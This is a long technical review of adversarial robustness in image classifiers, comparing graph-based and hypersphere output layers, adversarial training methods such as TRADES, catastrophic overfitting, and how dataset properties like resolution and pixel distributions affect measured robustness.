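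The units of the attack budget, ε, are also uncertain, because the networks took normalised images. The results suggest that ε is in normalised units too. The adversarially trained softmax network gets 71% of CIFAR-10 images right under iterative FGSM at ε = 0.05. If that were a raw pixel value, about 13/255, its accuracy would be far above the 50% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under seven steps of PGD at only 8/255. If 0.05 is in normalised units, it is about 3/255 in raw pixels, and 71% is unremarkable. Similarly, an undefended MNIST network's 8.48% error at 0.3 makes sense only if 0.3 means about 0.09 in raw pixels, or if the attack failed.

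### Signs that the exact gradient misleads

Weak attacks alone would make all three layers look more robust than they are. The comparison between them depends more on whether GLL's gradients are less useful to an attacker than softmax's.

The formula for the gradient gives a reason to expect this. A link contributes (uᵢ − uⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ), which is zero when the images at its two ends have the same score. If the images in a group are linked only to one another, and all the base images among them are cats, then every image in the group has a cat score of exactly 1 and the gradient is zero. The gradient would still be zero if a group of dogs lay just beyond the reach of the links. Good training makes such groups more likely, because it gathers each class together and separates it from the others. In practice a few weak links may remain, but the gradient through them can be tiny.

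Brown and colleagues trained an MNIST network with softmax, then replaced softmax with GLL for classification. They attacked the resulting classifier with FGSM, using first the gradient of the old softmax layer and then GLL's own gradient. GLL's own gradient did much less damage, which they call surprising and take as support for GLL being harder to attack. But both attacks had the same target and the same budget, so the softmax-gradient attack must have produced adversarial examples that the GLL-gradient attack missed. A white-box attack that does worse than one using a substitute gradient is a standard symptom of gradient masking. The experiment does not prove that masking also explains the main results, in which the network was trained through GLL from the start.

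With naturally trained networks on CIFAR-10, switching from FGSM to iterative FGSM raises softmax's error by 43 points and WNLL's by 34, but GLL's by less than 5. Adversarial training halves softmax's error under Carlini-Wagner but barely changes GLL's, which is 21.91% with it and 22.77% without. The small effect of both the stronger attack and the defence suggests that something other than the network's robustness was limiting the attacks on GLL.

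The contrast with WNLL is also hard to explain by robustness alone. Both layers spread labels through a graph, with somewhat different weights. Yet after natural training on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack causes 93.87% error with WNLL and 22.77% with GLL. Brown and colleagues conclude that training with exact gradients produces a more robust network. The gap may also arise because WNLL's linear stand-in gives the attacker a usable direction where the exact gradient is close to zero. Attacking the GLL network through a linear layer fitted to its features would help distinguish the two explanations.

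They tried much larger values of c, up to 10⁹ on MNIST and 10⁶ on CIFAR-10, and still found that the attack moved images less with GLL than with the other layers. They interpret the small movement as resistance. But when a Carlini-Wagner attack works, a more robust classifier forces larger changes, so small changes combined with high accuracy suggest that the attack is stuck. Raising c doesn't help if the gradient is exactly zero, because c only multiplies that gradient. A higher c also doesn't increase how far Adam can move in a fixed number of iterations.

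### Attacking a whole batch

Softmax classifies each image independently, but a graph layer's prediction for an image also depends on the base images and other unlabelled images in the batch. An altered image may therefore fool the classifier in one batch but not in another, so robust accuracy is undefined until the tester specifies the batch.

With a graph-based layer, an attacker can change the class of one picture by altering another, which no attack on a softmax classifier can do. In the four-image chain, suppose the attacker alters picture 1 so that its link to picture 2 weakens from 0.5 to 0.2, while the other weights stay the same. Picture 1's cat score rises from 0.78 to 0.83, but picture 2's falls from 0.56 to 0.42, so the layer now classifies picture 2 as a dog.

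Brown and colleagues attacked all the test images in a batch together. For FGSM and iterative FGSM on MNIST, a single graph held all 10,000 test images and 10,000 training images. Memory limits forced them to use much smaller graphs elsewhere, with 500 training images and either 250 test images (Fashion-MNIST) or 200 (CIFAR-10). They expect GLL to do better with larger graphs. Wang and Osher, who used 500 test and 500 base images, found that the number of test images per batch barely affected their attacks or defence.

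An attacker who controls a whole batch has more power than one who submits a single image among unaltered ones, but can easily waste it by following the gradient of the batch's total loss. Each image's step is then a compromise between changing its own class and changing the classes of its neighbours. Softmax avoids this conflict because its total loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each image. An attacker who submits a single image may not know the rest of the batch, on which the gradient depends. Attacking one image at a time in an otherwise unaltered batch would be closer to the usual test, though much slower.

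### Why a graph might help, and how to attack it

As a possible explanation, Brown and colleagues hypothesise that label propagation keeps an attacked image among images of its own class by averaging over neighbours. The hypothesis has some merit, because an image's score always lies between the lowest and highest scores of its neighbours. If all the neighbours are clearly cats, an attacker cannot turn the image into a dog by changing the link weights and has to give it new neighbours.

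The size of the pixel change needed for that depends on the feature extractor, as it does with prototype layers, and GLL does not limit how much the extractor can amplify a small change. Wang and Osher support a similar explanation with one attacked image from each dataset. The five training images nearest the MNIST digit all had the correct class, as did the three nearest the CIFAR-10 picture. Those attacks were not designed to move the features towards another class's training images, so an attack that was might well produce different neighbours.

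*Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs* (2022) derives a mathematical bound for the graph classifier itself and calls this "the first adversarial robust certification" for this type of classifier. Neither GLL nor WNLL has such a guarantee for a whole network, and Brown and colleagues leave one for future work.

An attack designed for these layers could avoid the graph's gradient. Like Tramèr and colleagues' attack on class centres, it could move the picture's features straight towards a target, in this case a base image of a wrong class or a cluster of such images. That would work even where the graph's gradient vanishes. Brown and colleagues tested GLL only against FGSM, iterative FGSM and the shortened Carlini-Wagner attack, so their results do not show whether it would withstand this one.

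## How much does adversarial training matter beside the choice of output layer?

In the tests so far, adversarial training has affected robustness far more than any change of output layer. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255, a naturally trained ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer network) had 4.9% accuracy under attack, while an adversarially trained one had 50.7% (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*). Hypersphere embedding, an output layer designed for adversarial training, adds about one percentage point when the attack is adapted to the layer.

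### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L low on the training images. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ can be any change within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is training on whatever the attacker finds. For CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

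1. Take a batch of images and shift each pixel by a random amount of up to 8 brightness levels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of 2 levels each to raise the loss.
3. At the attacked images, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, then discard the attacked images.

This takes eight gradient computations per batch, compared with one in natural training.

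The three-pixel cat-or-dog classifier from earlier shows the effect of such a step. Its weights are (2, −1, 1), and an image with pixels 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.6. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker changes the pixels to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which lowers the score to 0.2. One step of gradient descent on the attacked image, with a step size of 1, changes the weights to (2.090, −0.865, 1.045). This raises the score of the unaltered image to 0.66 and the score under attack to 0.263. A step on the unaltered image would also raise its score to 0.66, but would raise the score under attack to only 0.250. That step makes the weights larger overall, so the same pixel changes move the score further.

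Step 3 holds the perturbation fixed, although changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth, because the gradient at the worst-case image then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

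As Silva and Najafirad point out, an attack gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network has no adversarial examples, and a weak training attack can leave many of them in place.

### TRADES and the cost in natural accuracy

The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% natural accuracy after natural training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, analyse this cost by splitting the robust error into two parts:

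robust error = natural error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In their toy example, the data lie on a line cut into strips of width ε, with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. Pushing a point into the next strip also changes its correct label, which a sensible attack budget would rule out, so the example does not show that classifiers of photographs must also trade accuracy for robustness.

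Their training method, TRADES, minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f is the network's output after softmax. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the output for the attacked image with the output for the unaltered one, without using the label, and pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The attack has to start from slight random noise, because the second term has zero gradient at the original image. The factor 1/λ sets the trade-off:

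| 1/λ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.031 | MNIST, natural | MNIST, PGD at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On MNIST, the extra robustness barely reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task. On CIFAR-10, raising the factor from 1 to 5 adds six points of accuracy under attack but loses more than five on unaltered images. With a larger softmax network and a factor of 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which also uses softmax. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 2.4 points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network.

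### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM images is much cheaper than training on PGD images, but it can fail completely. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a failure in which the network resists the single-step attack used in training but not PGD. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks and tested them at 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

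| Training attack | Natural accuracy | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

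FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear in the pixels. A network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that one full step doesn't fool it, as in the two-pixel example earlier. Adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but FGSM no longer finds them during training.

A random start mostly delays the problem. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that it helps by making perturbations smaller on average, so the linear approximation is more accurate, but finds that it still fails when larger perturbations are allowed. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start postponed the collapse from about the 20th epoch (pass through the training images) to the 70th. Other remedies, reviewed in *SORA* (2026), add more noise to the attack or adjust its step size during training.

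Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in a ResNet-18 almost batch by batch. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to zero. Under a weaker, three-step PGD attack, robust accuracy appeared to rise, to as much as 86%. Anyone testing only with FGSM or a very short PGD run would have concluded that training was going well.

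Training does not reverse the collapse in PGD accuracy because the collapse barely changes the training loss. Pan tested models at points on a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. As a remedy, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. Combined with a penalty on differences between the logits for unaltered and attacked images, this prevented the collapse in every run, and the ResNet-18 kept 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

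Pan also describes how the output layer alone could produce this kind of failure. If the last layer's weights change so that the correct logit exceeds the others by a larger margin, every prediction can stay the same while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially. A short attack may then stall. The same masking occurs in defensive distillation, but it can't explain the whole collapse, because Pan's cosines show that the gradient's direction also changed.

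### Hypersphere embedding

An ordinary logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) scales both vectors to length 1 and drops the constants, so only the cosine remains. For the toy picture with features (2, 1), the cosines are 0.89 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0 for ship.

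The training loss subtracts a margin of 0.2 from the correct class's cosine, then multiplies all the cosines by 15 before softmax. The toy cat picture's cosine would therefore be 0.69 before the multiplication, and the network has to align the picture's features more closely with the cat weights to compensate.

Normalising the features may also strengthen the attack used in adversarial training, which should give better training images. If the output layer adds no constants (bias terms), changing the length of the feature vector never changes the predicted class, so an attack that alters the length wastes part of its allowed perturbation. Two steps of PGD reduced a naturally trained network's accuracy to 50.4%, or to 33.8% when the attack normalised the features first.

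Hypersphere embedding was tested with three kinds of adversarial training: PGD, TRADES, and adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits for an image and its attacked version. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with the ordinary output layer and then with hypersphere embedding. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the white-box attacks tested.

| Training method | Natural | PGD, 20 steps | Lowest under any attack |
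|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.8% → 86.2% | 54.0% → 59.4% | 51.2% → 52.5% |
| Logit pairing | 87.2% → 89.9% | 52.3% → 57.7% | 49.6% → 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.6% → 84.9% | 56.5% → 62.0% | 53.6% → 53.5% |

The new layer's gain of more than five points under the usual PGD attack shrinks to about one point with PGD training and disappears with the other two methods. With logit pairing, the layer still raises natural accuracy by 2.7 points.

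Pang and colleagues adapted an attack to the output layer by using the training loss, with its margin and its factor of 15. This attack produced the lowest accuracy for the network trained with PGD, 52.5% after 500 steps, compared with 57.6% under standard PGD. The ordinary network kept 51.6% under 500 steps. Pang and colleagues say the result confirms the layer's benefit, and it does, but the adapted attack reduces that benefit from 6.0 points to 0.9.

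The difference probably arises because the cosines are multiplied by 15 only during training. Outside training, the logits are plain cosines between −1 and 1, so softmax can make the most likely class at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the least likely. An attack on cross-entropy then pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes almost equally. With the factor of 15, a lead of 0.2 in cosine makes one class e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as another, so the attack can concentrate on the nearest wrong class.

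The results of testing each component separately fit this explanation. Normalising only the features gave 54.5% accuracy under standard PGD and normalising only the weights gave 53.9%, about the same as the ordinary layer's 54.0%. Normalising both gave 59.0%, and only this combination limits the logits to the range from −1 to 1. Under the longest runs of two attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs, the new layer changed accuracy by only −1.3 to +0.8 points across the three training methods.

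On ImageNet, the new layer raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under 50 steps of standard PGD from 31.4% to 39.9%. The true improvement may be much smaller, because the same attack exaggerated the gain on CIFAR-10.

Later work has built on the same layer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two training penalties based on the angles. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) applies adversarial training to datasets in which some classes have few images. It analyses a linear layer whose features and class weights all have length 1, with the class weights spread nearly evenly in direction. Its proof of robustness also assumes a Lipschitz constant for the feature extractor, so, as with prototype layers, well-separated classes guarantee little unless that constant is small.

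The evidence for graph-based layers after adversarial training is weaker still, because the attacks on WNLL and GLL were poorly suited to them.

### Defences that make adversarial training worse

Combining a new component with adversarial training might seem safe, since the network should be at least as robust as with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found otherwise in their study of thirteen published defences. For four defences that used adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

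| Added component | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% |
| One detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |

Adversarial training alone gives a ResNet-18 more than 40% accuracy under attack, so the first two combinations made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues also report that the third is less robust than ordinary PGD training. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, had little effect, since the same network kept 42.5% accuracy without it.

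The k-winners-take-all function keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. PGD therefore finds few adversarial examples during training, and the network trains on images that are hardly harder than the originals, with results similar to natural training. Tramèr and colleagues overcame these abrupt changes by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of each image.

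ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The attack used in training did not average over the random deletions, so it probably missed the worst perturbations. An attack that averaged over 40 sets of deletions at each step reduced accuracy from 50% to 32%.

The third defence trains one detector for each class and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is low. Training made the detectors of the wrong classes give low scores to attacked images, but did not make the correct class's detector keep giving them high scores. An attacker could therefore lower the correct class's score as well as raise a wrong one.

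The basic cause of catastrophic overfitting, as of the first two failures, is that the attack stops finding adversarial examples during training. An output layer could do similar harm if its gradients mislead the attack, as GLL's may. Adversarial training with such a layer would then hide the weakness without removing it.

### Training method, network size and data

The next table compares the gain from hypersphere embedding with gains from other changes. The rows use different networks and attacks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For the two CIFAR-10 comparisons by Pang and colleagues, the accuracy under attack is again the lowest from any white-box attack.

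| Change | Source and dataset | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to adversarial training | Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 78.5% | 4.9% → 50.7% |
| Training with FGSM from a random start to training with PGD | Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% → 82.5% | 44.0% → 50.7% |
| PGD training to TRADES | Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% → 84.6% | 51.2% → 53.6% |
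| ResNet-50 to a wide 101-layer network | Pang and colleagues, ImageNet | 60.3% → 66.2% | 31.4% → 38.2% |
| Ordinary layer to hypersphere embedding, with PGD training | Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% → 86.2% | 51.2% → 52.5% |

The larger ImageNet network improved on both measures, whereas the changes in training method all lowered natural accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same class, even though natural training made the same networks accurate. But a bigger network does not always help much. When Pang and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network with hypersphere embedding, accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 53.2% to 53.7%, and natural accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The wider network's result was the best they knew of in 2020 without extra training data. They list no matching network with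 an ordinary output layer, so this result doesn't show how much the output layer contributed.

Extra data can have a larger effect. The pre-trained CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack with 1,000 restarts, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network under a lighter attack. Zhang and colleagues note that TRADES can also use unlabelled images, because the second term of its loss does not involve the label.

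More computing time does not by itself make a classifier more resistant to attack. Wong and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues' training with seven-step PGD took about 4,970 minutes. They cut this to 69 minutes with a different learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Their network had 50.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.8% for the original network under a weaker attack. However, their network was almost five points less accurate on unaltered images, and the two networks had different designs.

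### Can feature matching replace adversarial training?

Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim for a method that needs no adversarial training. They report that a naturally trained ResNet-18 using this method keeps 46.1% accuracy under attack, close to the 50.7% of an adversarially trained one, and has slightly higher natural accuracy (80.0% against 78.5%).

Their method stores the average features of each class at every block of layers in the network. For a new image, it measures the cosine between the image's features and each class average at each block. If the best overall match is below a threshold, the method treats the image as adversarial and replaces the network's usual answer with a vote among blocks 2, 3 and 4 for the class with the closest average. Other images keep the class from the ordinary output layer. The idea is that an attack pushes the features towards the wrong class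 mainly in the last layers, so the middle layers may still match the right one.

The attack was AutoPGD, the version of PGD that adapts its step size, run for 20 steps at 8/255 to maximise the cross-entropy of the network's ordinary output. The adversarially trained network uses that output as its actual decision, but the new method discards that output whenever it flags an image. The attack's loss does not reward changing the middle-layer features or avoiding the detector, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

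Sun and colleagues' settings may suit this particular attack better than others, because they picked the blocks by their accuracy on attacked images and set the threshold to separate attacked images from unaltered ones. Blocks 2 and 3 alone gave 37.9%, and all three gave 46.1%, so the choice of blocks matters a good deal.

Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated similar defences by matching features. One defence flagged images whose logits changed too much under random noise. Tramèr's team altered each image until its logits resembled those of an unaltered image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of the altered images. A refined version escaped detection entirely. Against another defence, which classified features from a pre-trained network, they matched those features and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. The same approach could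 work against Sun and colleagues' method, since moving the features in the middle blocks towards another class's averages could mislead both the detector and the vote. Sun and colleagues report no such attack, so the 46.1% is not evidence that their method can replace adversarial training.

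## Why are results on different image datasets hard to compare?

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, although the MNIST attacker could change each pixel almost ten times as much. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the number of pixels, the distance between classes and the spread of pixel values. Any of these differences can make the same output layer look strong on one dataset and weak on another.

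### The number of pixels

Because an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 change of up to ε√d, where d is the number of values in the image, the usual budgets give very different ℓ2 limits (the Imagenette row borrows the ImageNet budget):

| Dataset | Values per image (d) | ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Imagenette at 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 4/255 | 1.74 |
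| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

The ImageNet attacker has half the CIFAR-10 attacker's budget per pixel but can move the image 3.5 times as far in the ℓ2 norm.

Distances from the Carlini-Wagner attack have the same problem. Without the Lipschitz penalty, Khan and colleagues' prototype layer had a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.194 on CIFAR-10 and 0.387 on Imagenette, which makes the Imagenette classifier look twice as resistant. Dividing by √d gives a typical change per value of 0.0035 on both datasets, or 0.9 brightness levels. The match is approximate because some of their Imagenette distances changed by a quarter between runs. On MNIST, the same calculation gives 14 levels.

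In theory, too, larger images should be easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from a single neuron connected to all d pixels. Programmers usually initialise its weights with a typical size of 1/√d to keep the output at a steady scale. An ℓ∞ attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, so the d small effects, each about ε/√d, add up to about ε√d. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies this total by seven. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for most common kinds of untrained network, however the layers are arranged.

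In a test on trained networks, enlarging CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels left natural accuracy unchanged, but vulnerability grew roughly with √d, where d is the input dimension. Adversarial training weakened this effect and, when strong enough, removed it.

A second line of theory blames geometry instead of networks. In a cube with many dimensions, nearly every point of a region that fills less than half the cube lies close to the region's edge. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to images, treating each image as a point in the cube. Suppose the classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, and the density of the class's images never exceeds U. Then a random image of that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

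1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 93%. The formula does not contain d, but the cube's diagonal is √d long. A distance of 1 is therefore 1/28 of the diagonal for MNIST and 1/388 for ImageNet, and a change of that size is much harder to see in an ImageNet image.

The formula guarantees nothing for real photographs because U is too large. Most of the cube looks like static and real photographs occupy a tiny part of it, so U is enormous and the formula gives a probability below zero. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes and found that the volume a class occupies falls exponentially as resolution rises. Attacks still became easier with resolution on every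 kind of network they tried, including some built to be robust. They leave open whether the data or the networks cause this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the geometric effect from samples of real datasets and concluded that this effect is not the only cause of vulnerability.

Enlarged images help to separate the two explanations. Copying each pixel into a block adds no difficulty in principle, because a classifier can average each block and then classify the result as before. If no pixel in a block changes by more than ε, neither does the average. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks still became more vulnerable on such images, so in that experiment the added vulnerability came from the networks. Shafahi and colleagues also conclude that the data distribution matters more than dimension.

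*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how much robustness depends on the task. Images are drawn uniformly from all combinations of pixel values between 0 and 1, then labeled by whether the first pixel exceeds ½ or by whether the average pixel does. Both tasks have a perfect classifier. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can fool the first task's classifier on 6% of images, regardless of image size. For the second task, the attacker can fool it on at least 68% of images with 784 pixels and at least 92% of images with 3,072.

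### The distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. Their datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes and whose images they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. They left out a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

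| Dataset | Smallest distance | Budget they used | Half the distance, divided by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 18 |

Where the last column exceeds 1, no attacker can make two of these images from different classes identical while staying within the budget. At the more usual MNIST budget of 0.3, the ratio is only 1.2. MNIST at 0.3 is much easier than CIFAR-10 at 8/255 despite having a lower ratio, so class distance does not determine difficulty. The ratio is also a crude measure because it depends on the closest pair of images from different classes in the whole dataset and, within that pair, on the single pixel that differs most.

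Yang and colleagues proved that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists all changes smaller than r. It returns the class with the possible image nearest to the input. A change smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier still returns the correct class.

The catch is that this classifier has to know every possible image of each class. When Yang and colleagues let networks train on the test images too, accuracy under attack reached 99.9% or more on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. That is no fair test of a classifier, but it shows that ordinary networks can fit a robust solution to these images. Without such help, adversarial training gave the following results under ten steps of PGD:

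| Dataset and budget | Unaltered test images | Attacked test images | Attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN, 0.031 | 91.7% | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 90.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network had learned to resist attacks on its training images, but less than half of that resistance carried over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to help it generalise, raised the accuracy of TRADES on attacked CIFAR-10 test images from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it did not improve ordinary adversarial training.

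*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this kind of gap can arise even when a perfect robust classifier exists. In its construction, the sign of one input always determines the class, so a linear classifier learns the task easily. The other inputs also determine the class, even after small changes, but the function that maps them to the class is one of so many possibilities that a learner can hardly find it from examples.

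Results in the table are far better on Restricted ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though its images have four times as many values. Restricted ImageNet's perturbation budget is a sixth as large, it has five times as many training images, and its classes are broad. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

### The distribution of pixel values

Ding and colleagues came closer to isolating one cause. They altered the pixel values of whole datasets while keeping the pictures recognisable, then trained and attacked new networks on the altered images. They smoothed MNIST to blur the sharp edges of the digits. On CIFAR-10 they did roughly the opposite, pushing each value x towards 0 or 1:

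x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Pixel values stay the same at p = 2. At p = 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and as p grows without limit, every value approaches 0 or 1. The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Natural training, unaltered | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
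| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Going from the original CIFAR-10 to p = 8 lowers a naturally trained network's accuracy by less than two points, yet accuracy under attack rises by 35 points. No change of output layer has produced a gain that large that held up against a strong attack. Even brightening or darkening the photographs, as a different camera setting might, noticeably changed accuracy under attack.

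Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for why robustness differs between datasets. Letting the attacker push pixels below black or above white barely changed accuracy, so the limited room that pixel values near 0 or 1 leave an attacker explains little of the difference. Larger distances between classes are associated with greater robustness but do not fully explain it. When they reduced the contrast of the original and rounded MNIST digits until the average ℓ2 distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version, accuracy under attack still differed, at 91.3% on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the originals and 98.6% on the rounded ones.

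The same effect appears in Fashion-MNIST without any artificial smoothing. It has the same format and number of images as MNIST, but adversarial training gave only 65.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 95.1% on MNIST. When Ding and colleagues reduced the clothes to black-and-white outlines, the images became harder to recognise, and accuracy with natural training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%.

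### Why thresholding works on MNIST

On MNIST, rounding pixels to black or white undoes most of a 0.3 perturbation, since a change of that size can push only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across the 0.5 threshold. These pixels are mostly the grey edges of pen strokes, so rounding also lowers accuracy on unaltered digits only slightly.

A network can learn by itself to do something similar to rounding each pixel to black or white. A single filter can compute max(x − 0.3, 0), which is zero for a black pixel whatever the attacker adds within the budget of 0.3. A high score on MNIST may therefore be due more to the first layer than to the output layer. If a designer adds an exact rounding step, a standard attack may also fail because the step's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

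The rounding defence does not transfer to photographs. Rounding CIFAR-10 images lowers natural accuracy from 95.0% to 80.3%. The table's 79.7% accuracy under attack also overstates what the defence would achieve on ordinary photographs, where the attacker acts before the rounding and can flip any value within 8/255 of the threshold.

### Classes, training images and resizing

An untargeted attack only needs to cross the nearest class boundary, and a dataset with finer classes has more boundaries. ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for example, include many dog breeds. If a tester merges the breeds into one class, mistaking a terrier for a spaniel no longer counts as an error, so the same classifier's robust accuracy cannot fall. One can therefore infer little about robustness on the full ImageNet from results on Imagenette, which has only ten easy classes.

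More training images help on some datasets and not on others. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack stopped improving on MNIST at about 27,000 training images but was still rising on CIFAR-10 with the full 50,000. Imagenette has 9,469 training images. Khan and colleagues trained for 50 passes on every dataset, but with their batch sizes and a fifth of the images held out, this amounted to about 75,000 weight updates on MNIST, 15,600 on CIFAR-10 and 5,900 on Imagenette. They acknowledge that this schedule handicaps the Lipschitz penalty on Imagenette, where networks with the penalty learn more slowly.

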